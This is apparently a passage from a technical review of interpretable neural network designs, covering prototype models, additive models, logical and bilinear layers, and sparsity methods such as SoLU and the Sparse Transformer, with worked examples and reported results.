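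Online participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of its subject, and whether prototypes resembled their matching patches. In another test, they saw the ten prototypes most similar to an image, with their similarities and class numbers, and guessed the network's decision.

| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and patch similar | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
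| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

TesNet, which encourages the prototypes within a class to represent different things, had by far the best prototypes, but participants still found fewer than half of its matches similar. They saw two matches at a time and may sometimes have picked only the better one, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

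The high scores for guessing decisions don't contradict this, because people could often get the answer by adding up the similarities for each class number, without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same decision as the full network. The test shows that people can follow the final sum, except in ProtoPool, where a prototype can belong to several classes. It doesn't show that they understand why a patch and a prototype are similar.

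Davoodi and colleagues convincingly explain the poor matches. A prototype doesn't have to be close to an image, only closer than the prototypes of other classes. If an image's squared distance is 4 from the cat prototype and 9 from the dog prototype, its similarities to them are 0.22 and 0.11. With one prototype per class and equal weights, the network would choose "cat" even though neither prototype is a good match. A TesNet with one prototype for each of seven classes reached about 88% accuracy, although its prototypes had very little in common with the patches they matched.

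One response is to train on people's ratings of the prototypes. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) asks people to rate prototypes from 1 to 5, trains a second network to predict the ratings, and uses its predictions to improve ProtoPNet. The ratings depend on how much of the highlighted area covers the bird and whether the body part is distinctive. This could move prototypes off the background, but it doesn't directly teach the network which patches people find similar. The 2025 survey still says that the similarity these networks compute is not guaranteed to match the similarity people see, and calls for measures that match it better.

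### Prototypes in a language model

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so giving each prototype a separate weight for every token would require a lot of weights, about 51 million for 50,000 tokens and 1,024 prototypes. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Prototype Language Models* with a design called PRISM. Some of them work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B.

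PRISM keeps the transformer and adds prototypes just before the calculation of token scores. It compares the transformer's final vector, z, with every prototype and keeps only the most similar ones, 16 out of 1,024 in a typical small model. It then multiplies each of these prototypes by its similarity and adds the results. As in Steerling-8B, a residual holds whatever is left:

z = sum of (similarity × prototype) + residual

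Suppose z is (0.8, 0.6) and the only active prototype is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the prototype contributes (0.8, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.6). If the output weights for the token "glue" are (2, 1), its score is 2.2, with 1.6 from the prototype and 0.6 from the residual.

The score would still be 2.2 with any other prototype, because the residual always makes up the difference. The equation alone therefore doesn't make a model interpretable. Training has to make the residual small and the prototypes meaningful. It reduces the residual's size along with the usual next-token error, and pulls each prototype towards the nearest token vector and each token vector towards the nearest prototype.

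A PRISM prototype is the centre of a group of similar contexts, and people interpret it by reading the training passages closest to it and the tokens it makes more likely. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM has no projection step to tie each prototype to a single training example. Ley and colleagues argue that this would be too narrow, because many words could follow a passage but the training text contains only one of them.

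In one example, the model continues a children's story in which something broken can be fixed "with a little". One prototype favours "bit", as in "a little bit". Another favours practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third favours "love", "care" and "kindness".

Ley and colleagues tested how the clustering part of training affected models with 124 million weights, trained on simple stories. *Coverage* is the average similarity between a prototype and its closest token vector. *Rank* is the position of the correct token in the active prototypes' lists of favoured tokens, with the prototypes that contributed most counting more heavily.

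| Clustering | Next-token error | Coverage (higher is better) | Rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 |

Mild clustering provides most of the benefit with almost no increase in error. The improvement in rank is better evidence than the improvement in coverage, because clustering directly trains the model to increase coverage. In a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with standard clustering.

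Neither measure shows whether people would find the contexts behind a prototype similar. Coverage depends on distances between the model's own vectors, and relying on such distances was ProtoPNet's mistake. Prototypes that favour specific words are easier to name, but a name based on those words describes the prototype's effect on the output and may omit what activates it.

The residual also matters more than its size suggests. With standard clustering, removing it raised the next-token error by 0.64, which means that the model typically gave the correct token only about half its previous probability. Removing the prototypes raised the error by 8.08, so Ley and colleagues are right to conclude that the prototypes account for most of the model's predictive performance.

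Training the prototypes from the start gave much higher coverage. PRISM reached 0.987, but when Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an ordinary model that was already trained, coverage reached at most 0.473, with almost the same error. PRISM's later layers also became more organised around the prototypes, but it still computes z in the same way as an ordinary transformer.

For larger models, with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights, Ley and colleagues report that average accuracy on standard tasks was either higher than that of matched ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points lower. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the effect on accuracy at the scale of leading models is unknown. They also report that suppressing chosen prototypes can remove unwanted behaviours without further training and without measurably reducing text quality.

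### Layers that mix archetypes

ProtoPNet and PRISM apply prototypes near the output, so the layers before them can compute almost anything. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov et al., 2026) describes a network that can apply a similar constraint after several layers. The network represents each input as a mixture of *archetypes*, which are extreme examples rather than typical ones. The weights in the mixture can't be negative and must add up to 1.

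If a layer has two units and three archetypes, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the possible mixtures form a triangle with the archetypes at its corners. With any number of units and archetypes, the mixtures form a polytope.

| Layer's output | Weights on the three archetypes | Passed to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | (0.2, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) |

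The output in the second row is outside the triangle, so the network replaces it with the nearest point inside. It discards the difference and passes only this point to the next layer, so the weights and the archetypes together fully describe what that layer receives. PRISM is less strict because its residual preserves everything the prototypes leave out.

The weights aren't always unique. If four archetypes form a square, its centre is an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners, so two different sets of weights describe the same activations. Wedenborg and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no archetype is a weighted sum of the others, which is only possible when there are no more archetypes than units.

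The archetypes are weighted averages of points that the network learns from the training data without labels. People interpret an archetype by looking at the training images closest to it or with the largest weight on it. In a three-archetype autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing, these images showed tops, trousers and shoes. In a network trained on photographs, one archetype's images showed small snakes in a scene and another's showed the scale pattern of a hognose snake. In a new photograph of a snake, the second archetype mainly described the patches on the snake's head.

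These are chosen examples, and neighbouring images may share something other than what a person notices, as with the JPEG marks. Wedenborg and colleagues also removed the archetype with the largest weight from an input's mixture and rescaled the others, which changed more predictions than removing a random archetype. This confirms that later layers use the mixture, but a large effect on predictions isn't surprising, because removing the archetype with the largest weight usually changes the mixture most. The experiment doesn't test whether people understand the archetypes.

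Accuracy was generally lower than for ordinary networks, but the difference varied:

| Images | Ordinary network | With archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.47% | 94.46% |
| Blood cells | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Skin conditions | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Tissue samples | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (ImageNet-100) | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1k) | 81.2% | 78.6% |

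Wedenborg and colleagues emphasise that the ImageNet networks keep 96.9% of the ordinary networks' accuracy. But on ImageNet-100 the error rate rises by about half, from 5.4% to 8.3%. In the three largest networks, including the one for CIFAR-10, the archetypes come after a network already trained without them, and only a simple classifier follows. The medical networks apply archetypes after two hidden layers, but they are small and have few classes, so it remains unknown how much accuracy a large network would lose if many of its layers were constrained.

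## Networks with a fixed rule for combining inputs

A designer can also fix the rule that combines the parts of a network, such as a sum, a logical "and" or a product, and train only the parts. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks often end with a simple sum, but it comes after layers that can compute almost anything. The networks in this section apply their rule directly to the inputs or inside the hidden layers.

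### One curve for each input

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) introduced the neural additive model in *Neural Additive Models*. It is meant for data in tables, such as patient records. Each input has its own small network, and the model adds their outputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f_K(x_K)

Each f is an ordinary multilayer network with one input and one output, so a graph of its output against its input shows everything it does. Its hidden units may be as hard to interpret as any others, but nobody needs to interpret them to understand f.

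Suppose a model of hospital deaths has b = -2. For one patient, the curves give 1.2 for age, -0.3 for blood pressure and 0.1 for temperature. Adding these to b gives a score of -1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 27% probability of death. The program shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means the input raises the patient's risk above the baseline. A person with the graphs, b and a calculator could reproduce every prediction exactly.

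Real data can contain sudden jumps, which ordinary small networks tend to smooth over. Agarwal and colleagues also tried units that multiply their input by e^w instead of w. A weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55, so small changes in the weight can produce a steep jump. On intensive-care records, these units produced much more jagged curves than ordinary ones. The two models were about equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy could not show which jumps were real.

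They compared additive models with ordinary networks and with linear models, which only multiply each input by a weight and add the results:

| Task | Measure | Linear | Additive | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | AUC (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Credit-card fraud | AUC (higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| California house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
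| Credit scores | Error (lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |

The additive model matches the ordinary network on the first two tasks, but its error is 5% higher for credit scores and 14% higher for house prices. Location may explain much of the difference for houses. The curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but because the model can't represent particular combinations of longitude and latitude, it adds the same amount for a cheap town far north of San Francisco at the same longitude.

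### Why a sum of curves cannot compute exclusive-or

The staircase lamp is the simplest case in which a combination matters. It computes exclusive-or: it is on when exactly one switch is up. Let f be the curve for the bottom switch and g the curve for the top one. An additive model would have to satisfy four equations:

neither switch up: b + f(0) + g(0) = 0

only the bottom switch up: b + f(1) + g(0) = 1

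only the top switch up: b + f(0) + g(1) = 1

both switches up: b + f(1) + g(1) = 0

Adding the first and last equations gives 2b + f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) = 0. Adding the middle two gives the same left-hand side, but it equals 2, so no curves f and g can satisfy all four equations. Counting the lamp as on whenever the score exceeds some threshold doesn't help, because the middle two scores would have to add up to more than the other two, and the totals are always equal.

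If the four cases are equally common, the additive model with the lowest squared error has two flat curves and always outputs 0.5. Someone looking at the curves might conclude that neither switch matters, although flipping either one always changes whether the lamp is on.

The usual remedy is to add a term for a pair of inputs, which a person can view as a coloured map with one input on each axis. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs, so the designer needs to select a few. Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier additive model, built from decision trees, that keeps at most ten pairs, chosen by how well they explain the errors left by the single-input curves. They say pairs would be easy to add to their own model but leave them out of their experiments. By a similar argument, a sum of pair terms still cannot compute the parity of three switches.

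Pair terms make the single-input curves harder to read. Suppose a patient's risk rises by 1 if they both smoke and have asthma, and is otherwise 0. Half of patients smoke and half have asthma, independently. Two models make identical predictions:

| | Constant | Each condition's curve (absent, present) | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 if both are present, otherwise 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | -0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 if both or neither are present, otherwise -0.25 |

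In model 2, smoking appears to raise everyone's risk, but the pair term cancels this increase for people without asthma. Requiring every row and column of the pair term's map to average zero would select model 2, so the curves and the map would no longer depend on chance. But a person would still have to read them together.

### What correlated inputs do to the curves

Correlated inputs cause a similar problem even without pair terms. Suppose the records contain two thermometer readings, s and t, which were equal for every patient in the training data. If the correct score is twice the temperature, these three models fit equally well:

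| Model | Score when s = 1 and t = 1 | Score when s = 1 and t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | 2 | 2 |
| s + t | 2 | 1 |
| 5s - 3t | 2 | 5 |

In the last model's curve, a higher reading lowers the predicted risk. The curve accurately describes the model but is misleading about patients. Agarwal and colleagues train up to 100 models and draw their curves on the same graph, with shading to show where data are plentiful. If the curves spread apart, the data do not determine the shape. The shape could still be wrong even if they agree, because every model might divide the effect between correlated inputs in the same way.

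Correlated inputs also make it harder to correct a model's bias. Agarwal and colleagues trained an additive model on records of defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend, and its graph for race showed a higher predicted risk for black defendants than for white or Asian ones. An investigator can set that graph to zero. Agarwal and colleagues advise doing this after training, because a model trained without race can shift the bias to inputs correlated with race.

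An additive version of Lipton's pneumonia model would have a graph on which asthma lowers the risk, so a doctor could notice the mistake and flatten the graph. If the records also included earlier hospital visits, some of the mistake could remain in the curve for those visits.

To be interpretable, additive models also need inputs that mean something to people. A curve for the brightness of one pixel is easy to draw, but it shows almost nothing about how a network recognises a cat.

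In *CoFrNets*, Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) build the curves from continued fractions instead of multilayer networks. An example is a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/a₂), where each a is a weight times the input. In a fuller version, each a is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the fraction can represent combinations of them. People can interpret this version by expanding it into a series of terms such as x₁ and x₁x₂. These expansions quickly become long, so Puri and colleagues recommend algebra software for all but the shallowest fractions.

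### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A sum of curves can compute exclusive-or if another curve follows the sum. Adding the two switches gives 0, 1 or 2, and a curve that equals 0, 1 and 0 at those points gives the right answer. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem extends this idea to every continuous function of several inputs within a bounded range:

output = sum over q of Φ_q(sum over p of φ_{q,p}(x_p))

Here every φ and Φ is a function of one variable. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network uses this pattern with any number of layers. Each connection applies a learned function to its input instead of multiplying it by a weight, and each unit adds the results.

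*Singularity Formation* (2026) describes the original hope that these networks would extract formulas from scientific data. An ordinary network may approximate a formula accurately without revealing it. But if the two curves in the first layer of one of these networks look like logarithms and the curve applied to their sum looks like an exponential, a scientist can recognise multiplication, because exp(ln x + ln y) = xy.

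Interpreting the curves works best in small networks with named inputs. In a deeper layer, the input to each curve is a sum of the outputs of earlier curves, and that sum may have no name. In a language model, even the inputs to a feed-forward layer are unnamed numbers.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) tested the design as a replacement for ordinary feed-forward layers on a standard benchmark for models trained on little text, and found no consistent advantage. Scores differed by less than one point on two tests, including the grammar test BLiMP, and the ranges over ten random seeds overlapped. The only robust difference on the main grammar test reversed on a supplementary one. The paper still recommends the curves as tools for interpretability, because researchers can measure them throughout a small model, where they are smooth and fairly simple. However, the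 shape of a curve doesn't explain what its input represents.

### Units that compute "and" and "or"

Networks can also combine inputs using logical rules. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose units each compute an "and" or an "or". The weights lie between -1 and 1. For an "and" unit, a weight of 1 means an input must be present, -1 means it must be absent, and 0 means it is irrelevant. Intermediate values express the probability that the requirement belongs to the rule.

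Let c be the probability that an input property is present and A its weight. If the events are independent, the definition of an "and" unit leads to a product with one factor for each input:

factor for a positive weight = 1 - A × (1 - c)

factor for a negative weight = 1 - |A| × c

For example, a unit has nearly learned the concept "green ball" but still gives some weight to heaviness. It receives a light ball that is probably green:

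| Property | Weight | Probability that it is present | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The unit's activation is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72. If further training reduces the weight for "heavy" to 0, the activation becomes 0.9. The full design also has a number for relevant facts missing from the data. If the records don't include colour, this number can represent the probability that a ball is green.

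Two "and" units with weights of (1, -1) and (-1, 1) compute "bottom switch up and top switch down" and the reverse. An "or" unit then combines their outputs to compute exactly whether the lamp is on. The two "and" units compute the same features as hidden units C and D in the original lamp network, but a person can read their meaning directly from the weights.

Perreault and colleagues also trained a network on finished games of tic-tac-toe to predict whether the player using crosses had won. It recovered the exact rules, which amount to an "or" of eight "ands", one for each winning line of three squares. They compared this network with an earlier design that also has "and" and "or" units but ends with a weighted sum. That design spread the rules over many hidden units, so no single unit corresponded to a winning line. Logical hidden units were evidently not enough to make the rules readable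 when the output could combine those units freely.

The rules are also readable because the inputs have names, such as "cross in the centre square". The inputs to a logical unit deep inside a language model have no names, so its rules are harder to read.

### A logical layer in a language model

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, put logical units into a transformer with 125 million weights. Each pair of units starts with two weighted sums of the layer's inputs and squeezes them into values between 0 and 1, called A and B. The units then output:

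A and B = A × B

A and not B = A × (1 - B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. If B always stays at 0.5, both outputs are half of A, and the pair behaves like one ordinary unit. The architecture fixes the formula but doesn't guarantee that B contributes anything.

Before training language models, Oskin used parity to test what different units can compute. The networks had only feed-forward layers, and the table gives the longest string of bits for which they reached at least 75% accuracy, averaged over five runs:

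| Type of unit | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 7 |
| Product of two unrestricted sums | 2 | 8 |
| Product of two values between 0 and 1 | 7 | 7 |
| "And" and "and not" | 8 | 8 |

The logical units did best with a single layer, though most of their advantage came from multiplying values between 0 and 1, not from "not". In the language model, they had little effect on prediction. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so lower is better:

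| | Ordinary model | Logical model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity after one pass through the text | 19.00 | 19.11 |
| Perplexity after two passes | 18.32 | 18.36 |
| BLiMP after one pass | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| BLiMP after two passes | 0.823 | 0.790 |

The two models have almost the same loss, which makes this comparison fairer than most. The logical model was worse at grammar, including the use of words such as "any" and "ever" that depend on negation, even though its units can express "not" directly. Oskin trained each model only once, and the logical units used a quarter of each feed-forward layer's weights. Every model in which they used more than half broke down during training. A fully logical version broke down after about 16,000 of 272,687 steps.

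Every logical unit has an exact formula, but most are still hard to interpret. Oskin looked for pairs in which A is selective and B makes a real difference when A is active, and found fewer than ten among the model's 4,608, almost all in the first layer. In the clearest pair, A is active mostly for common tokens such as commas and "the". "A and B" keeps these tokens, while "A and not B" picks out content words such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". These descriptions still need to be tested on new text.

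The formulas are explicit, but most of the values they combine are still polysemantic. For example, a unit might compute exactly "A and not B", where A responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and B responds to tax law, capital letters and French. A person who knows this still can't say what the unit represents.

Training also determined how much of the available logic the network used. When Oskin trained similar layers on parity, the share of units that combined two informative values rose from under 1% to about 48% just as the network learned the task. In the language model, the average value of "A and B" in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over training. Keeping B informative apparently did little to improve next-token prediction.

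Removing one of the readable units hardly changed the model's predictions, because other units carried the same information. Oskin then removed the whole direction associated with the clearest unit from the layer's output. This raised the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The predictions therefore depend on the feature but very little on the individual unit.

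The units above combine features of one token, so Oskin added others that keep a fading record of earlier tokens:

memory now = the larger of (activation now) and (γ × previous memory)

The model learns a separate decay factor γ for each unit. The median unit's memory halves in about 1.5 tokens, which corresponds to a γ of 0.63. One unit has an activation of 0.95 at "rather". Without further activation, its memory falls to 0.60 at the next token and 0.38 at the one after. The unit makes "than" more likely, but its average activation at "than" is 0.05.

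Other units connect words such as "made" with "by", "turning" with "into" and "neither" with "nor". The best version with memory raised the BLiMP score to 0.810 after one pass, which matched the ordinary model, but it scored the same after two passes and fell behind. Oskin estimates that people could name the components that account for about 2% of this model's weights. The estimate relies on a rough automatic measure, but it suggests that most of the network is unreadable.

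### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), takes a different approach. It makes no attempt to give each unit a logical meaning, but uses a rule simple enough for algebra to reveal what a whole layer computes. Each unit in a *bilinear* layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs:

activation = (w · x) × (v · x)

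Many current language models use similar layers but apply a nonlinear function to one of the sums before multiplying. Leaving out that function means that any weighted combination of the layer's units is a sum over pairs of inputs, with a fixed number for each pair. These numbers form a symmetric table, and every such table has a set of perpendicular directions, its *eigenvectors*, that turn the calculation into a sum of squares:

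output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + ...

Each e is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ gives the strength and sign of its effect. The terms add, so a person can study them one at a time.

For the lamp, write a raised switch as 1 and a lowered one as -1. A unit that multiplies the two inputs then outputs -1 exactly when the lamp is on. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, -1), and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and -0.5:

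x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 - (x₁ - x₂)²/4

| Switches | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the bottom one up | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Only the top one up | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Both up | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first term detects switches in the same position, and the second detects switches in different positions. This description comes from the weights alone, without running the network on any examples.

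Pearce and colleagues did the same for networks trained on handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detected the bottom. The strongest eigenvector was similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas sparse autoencoders often find different features each time.

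The eigenvectors looked like parts of digits only when Pearce and colleagues added noise to the training images. Without the noise, some eigenvectors had large weights on stray pixels near the edge, which revealed that the network had overfitted. They used those eigenvectors to construct a pattern of edge pixels that made the network misclassify digits, confirming that the stray pixels affected its decisions.

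In another experiment, a network was trained to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. One eigenvector stood out, and it matched the picture. A single eigenvector is enough because the match is squared, so a strong positive match and a strong negative match both give a large positive number.

Language models are harder to analyse because their layers lack obvious output directions such as "digit 5". Pearce and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features instead, so they were no longer working from the weights alone. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that makes words such as "good" more likely when the current word is "not" and earlier layers favour words such as "bad". Two eigenvectors account for most of this circuit. On its own, a feature for negative words activates both eigenvectors about equally,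 and their contributions cancel because they have opposite signs. Adding a feature for "not" strengthens the positive eigenvector's activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

Two eigenvectors per feature can approximate the activations of many output features. For most features, the correlation between the approximate and true activations was above 0.75 when the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56% of the variance, so two eigenvectors give a useful summary but leave out much of the variation.

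Bilinear layers reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. Pearce and colleagues report that language models with bilinear layers reach the same error as models with the usual gated layers when both train for the same time, and a marginally higher error when both train on the same amount of text. They also cite earlier work in which bilinear layers outperformed ordinary layers.

They warn that nothing guarantees monosemantic eigenvectors. The requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular is one problem, because features in superposition usually aren't. Take the three features at 120 degrees from the earlier triangle, and let a layer's output be the sum of their squared readouts. For hidden activations h₁ and h₂, the output simplifies to:

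output = 1.5 × (h₁² + h₂²)

Any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors of this function, so the three features no longer appear in the description. The analysis still describes the output exactly, but it can't recover features that are no longer distinct in the output.

### Networks derived from an algorithm

A designer can also start with a complete algorithm and build a network that carries out its steps. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) show in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that such a network can lose the algorithm's meaning during training. The architecture stays the same, but the meaning of each step also depends on the weights, which training changes.

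A filter with weights (1, -1) subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. It outputs 0 wherever brightness is uniform, so it detects edges. If training changes the weights to (1.2, -0.7), an area with a uniform brightness of 1 gives 0.5, so "edge detector" is no longer an accurate name for the filter, even though its position in the network hasn't changed.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on labelled images to classify textures. They set each network's initial weights so that it exactly carried out the *scattering transform*. This algorithm applies small filters called wavelets, each of which responds to changes in brightness at a particular scale and direction. It then takes the size of each response, applies wavelets again and averages the results over the image. In some versions, training included a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and the initial ones.

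On a collection of texture photographs, the accuracies were:

| Network | Trained on 10% of the data | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm with a trained classifier | 17.15% | 35.42% |
| Started from the algorithm, no penalty | 19.32% | 43.25% |
| Started from the algorithm, strong penalty | 19.08% | 40.80% |
| Same architecture with random starting weights | 11.06% | 34.10% |

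Training improved on the fixed algorithm, and training with the strong penalty on all the data still gave about two thirds of that improvement. To test whether the filters were still wavelets, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each filter's weights added up to about zero, as a wavelet's must, and compared each filter with the most similar wavelet. The network with random starting weights failed the first check outright. The networks that started from the algorithm did much better, and the penalty kept their filters closer to the original scales and directions.

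This is good evidence that the architecture alone does not determine what its filters mean. The penalty helps, but it only limits how far the weights move, and the least wavelet-like filters still drifted as training data increased. Even if every filter remained a perfect wavelet, a person would still have to work out how the classifier uses a long list of texture statistics.

Converting an algorithm into a neural network can lose some of the algorithm's meaning before training starts. In *Symbolic Branch Networks*, Rodríguez-Salas (2025) converts a set of decision trees into a network with one hidden unit for each branch. Each unit receives only the inputs that its branch tests, and training can't add connections. Rodríguez-Salas reports that the network matches or beats XGBoost, a leading tree-based method, on most of 28 datasets.

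The conversion keeps the list of inputs but discards the thresholds and the direction of each test. Suppose one branch covers patients over 60 and another covers patients of 60 or under, and both then test blood pressure. The units for these two branches begin with identical incoming weights, because the method sets those weights by how often the tree uses each input. A person can see that both units depend on age and blood pressure, but can't recover the original rules from those connections.

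## Networks in which few units are active at a time

A fixed rule for combining units helps little when each unit already mixes several features. Other designs aim to reduce this mixing by letting only a few units in a layer be active for each input, so that units compete to be active.

### Why competition should separate features

Suppose one unit responds to both dogs and tax law. In an ordinary layer this does little harm, because other units are also active and the next layer can use them to tell the two apart. If the network allows only one active unit and this is the one, the next layer receives nearly the same signal in both cases and can't predict different words for them. Training can reduce this error by giving each feature its own unit.

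The remedy requires enough units for the features, so designers who restrict activity usually make the layer wider as well.

A looser limit still leaves room for superposition. Four units with two active at a time can form six pairs. The layer could assign one feature to each pair, so that every unit responds to three features. This code would fail when two features occur together, because representing both takes three or four active units, but it would work well for features that rarely coincide. A layer with 8,192 units and eight active has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible combinations. Competition therefore makes mixing less useful but doesn't rule it out, so experiments are needed to find out what the units represent.

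### SoLU and the features that came back

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a soft form of competition in language models at Anthropic. They replaced the usual function in each feed-forward layer with:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each unit's total, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all the units. This gives positive shares that add up to 1. Each unit outputs its total multiplied by its share.

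| Totals of four units | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |

The first two patterns, treated as vectors, both have length 4. SoLU leaves the pattern in one unit almost unchanged but shrinks the pattern spread over four units to length 1. A feature with its own unit therefore has a stronger effect on the next layer than a feature spread over several units.

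SoLU made units much easier to interpret, but a model with it predicted only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. Models with both SoLU and LayerNorm predicted about as well as ordinary ones at every size tested, up to 50 billion weights.

Some of the researchers looked at text that strongly excited each unit, without knowing which model the unit came from. They spent a minute or two on each unit and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of units were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. They examined 60 units per model, so that difference is about five units and could easily be chance. A 16-layer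 model with LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so part of the gain probably didn't come from SoLU.

The larger problem was that LayerNorm can undo the shrinking. It turns both (4, 0, 4, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) into (1, -1, 1, -1), so a feature that SoLU has made ten times weaker returns to full strength. LayerNorm also cancels the sum in the softmax, because that sum is the same for every unit, so the next layer receives exactly what it would if each unit had output x × eˣ independently of the others. The competition between units therefore changes the activations that people inspect but not the input to the next layer.

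Elhage and colleagues found signs that the trained network used this. One unit seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". In an informal check that was not blind, a researcher sorted about a thousand of the unit's examples, taken before and after LayerNorm, and found far more unrelated text among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The team concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to see while hiding others, but still considered it an improvement.

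They later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because when a design encourages a unit's strongest activations to look interpretable, those activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones. The 60% figure should therefore not be read as the share of units with a single meaning.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues use a hard limit instead. Each feed-forward layer of their Sparse Transformer sets negative totals to zero, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

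layer output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x))

V_in and V_out are the tables of weights into and out of the units. If K is 2 and four units have totals of 3, -1, 0.5 and 2, their activations become 3, 0, 0 and 2. The layer's output is then 3 times the first unit's output vector plus 2 times the fourth's. The other two units contribute nothing, since there is no LayerNorm before V_out that could make their activations nonzero again.

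Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, one for each combination of seven widths and five settings for K, the maximum number of units in a layer that can be active at each token (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Each layer has 256 × M units, where M is a width multiplier. They mostly analyze the model with M = 32 and K = 8, which has 8,192 units per layer.

They scored 100 randomly chosen units with the five-step naming procedure, in which guessing gives 0.5:

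| Model | Units per layer | Naming score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| No limit, same prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| No limit, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| At most eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Both larger unlimited models are needed as comparisons. The loss-matched one has only an eighth as many units as the Sparse Transformer, so a comparison with it alone can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of width. The other has the same width as the Sparse Transformer, which removes that problem, but it predicts better and so isn't matched on loss.

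Increasing the number of units from 1,024 to 8,192 without limiting how many could be active raised the score by 0.062. Adding the limit raised it by a further 0.199, about three quarters of the total gain. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity rather than width, which is slightly overstated because width also contributed, but the intervals leave little doubt that the limit made a large difference.

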